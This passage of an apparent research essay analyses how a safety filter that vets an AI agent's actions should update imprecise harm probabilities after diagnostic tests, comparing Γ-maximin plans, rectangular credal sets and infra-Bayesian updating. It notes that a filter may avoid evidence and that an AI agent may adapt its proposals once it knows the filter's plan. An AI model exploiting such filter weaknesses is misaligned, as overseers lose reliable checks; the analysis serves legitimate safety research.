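The simplest way to remove the inconsistency is to evaluate complete plans at the beginning and then carry out the best one. The diagnostic tool has four plans.

| Plan | Expected utility | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install whatever the result | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Install only after red | 0.5 − 100*x* | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Install only after green | 100*x* − 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
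| Never install | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Γ-maximin chooses to install regardless of the test result, so the filter loses nothing by running the test. E-admissibility and maximality discard only the plan of never installing.

Kikuti and colleagues call an agent that commits itself in this way resolute. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and takes them as given, while a myopic agent chooses at each step without considering what it will do later. With Γ-maximin, the resolute filter runs the test and installs the patch, the sophisticated filter skips the test and installs the patch, and the myopic filter runs the test and then vetoes the patch.

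Sophisticated choice needs no commitment and secures the certain gain in the grid example. But a safety filter that avoids evidence is a poor design, because it would give its developer a reason to monitor less and could do nothing about unrequested evidence.

Kikuti and colleagues prefer sophisticated choice to resoluteness, partly because a decision maker with limited computing power cannot compare all possible plans. Planning is harder still for a filter, because the AI agent chooses what to propose next and may choose differently once it knows the plan. A resolute filter must also act against its own rule. After the test, it permits a patch whose harm probability could be 0.012, although it would veto a patch with the same probability interval and no history.

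A resolute filter can be hard to defend when one result is rare. Suppose the tool reports red only 5% of the time. After a red result, the harm probability could be as high as 0.006 / 0.05 = 0.12, while after green it is at most about 0.0063. A filter that applies Γ-maximin after each result installs the patch only after green, which has an expected utility between 0.35 and 0.95. The best plan by Γ-maximin is still to install whatever the result, because its worst-case expected utility is 0.4 rather than 0.35. The resolute filter follows that plan, so it ignores a rare alarm that may be perfectly accurate in order to raise its worst-case expected utility by 0.05, and many designers would rather heed the alarm.

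### Enlarging the credal set

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the credal set so that a plan that is optimal under Γ-maximin remains optimal as observations arrive. They require the set to be rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of the probabilities it allows for an observation and the probabilities it allows after each result.

The set for the diagnostic tool is not rectangular. It contains distributions with a harm probability of 0.012 after red and others with 0.012 after green, but none with both, because the harm probability before the test would then be 0.012 instead of 0.006. Making the set rectangular means adding that distribution, along with every other combination of the probabilities allowed after red and after green. The harm probability before the test then ranges from 0 to 0.012.

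With this larger set, the filter vetoes the patch both before and after the test, so its decisions are consistent and avoiding the test no longer has any advantage. But this consistency comes from discarding the only precise information the filter had, that the harm probability was 0.006. The filter now vetoes an action with a known positive expected utility because someone plans to run a test of unknown relevance.

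The problem grows with the number of tests. Suppose the filter expects several such tools, each of which reports red or green with probability 0.5 whatever the earlier tools reported. Each new result can double the upper probability of harm, which can reach 0.024 after two tests and 0.77 after seven. After eight tests, each combination of results has a probability of 1/256, or about 0.004. This is less than the total harm probability of 0.006, so harm could be certain given any one combination. To be rectangular, the set would have to allow every harm probability from 0 to 1 before the first test.

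A rectangular set also has to match the order in which observations arrive. If the designer adds a monitoring tool or moves an existing one to a later stage, the set changes, and the verdict on an action may change even though there is no new evidence against it. Rectangularity is more reasonable when the uncertainty arises separately at each step. In the storm example from Safeguarded AI, the number of lines lost tonight may give the modellers no information about the number lost tomorrow. Every combination of the two is then possible, so the credal set should contain them all even if rectangularity were not required.

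### Keeping track of the branch not taken

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism changes the updating rule rather than the credal set. Ordinary updating takes each distribution separately, discards the outcomes inconsistent with the observation, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The infra-Bayesian rule instead keeps each distribution's original probabilities for the outcomes that are still possible, together with the utility that the agent would have expected in the branches that did not occur.

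For the diagnostic tool, suppose the result is red and the filter would have installed the patch after green. Under the distribution with parameter *x*, installing after red contributes 0.5 − 100*x* to the total, and the green branch contributes 100*x* − 0.1. The sum is 0.4 for every *x*. Vetoing after red contributes 0, leaving a total of 100*x* − 0.1, which could be as low as −0.1. The filter compares 0.4 with −0.1 and installs the patch. (The theory uses utilities between 0 and 1, but rescaling the patch's utilities does not change the comparison.)

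The green branch matters because the danger in both branches depends on the same unknown, *x*. If *x* is high, red is more dangerous than the average suggests and green is safer by the same amount. Ordinary updating after a red result counts the added danger in red but ignores the added safety in green. The infra-Bayesian filter counts both, so it stays with the plan that was best at the start and never does worse by looking at the result.

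The method depends on what the filter would have done in the other branch. If the filter assumes it would have vetoed the patch after green, installing after red could be worth −0.1 and vetoing is worth 0, so it vetoes. Vetoing after both results is therefore also a self-consistent plan, so the filter has to find the best overall plan before it can update correctly.

An auditor cannot check such a verdict from the current evidence alone. In the log, the auditor would see a permitted patch with a harm interval of 0 to 0.012 and a limit of 0.01, but the justification would depend on a green result that never appeared. To check it, the auditor would need the original credal set, the plan for both results and the utilities in the branch that did not occur. The method also installs the patch after a rare red result, when the harm probability could be 0.12, because it carries out the plan that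 was best at the start.
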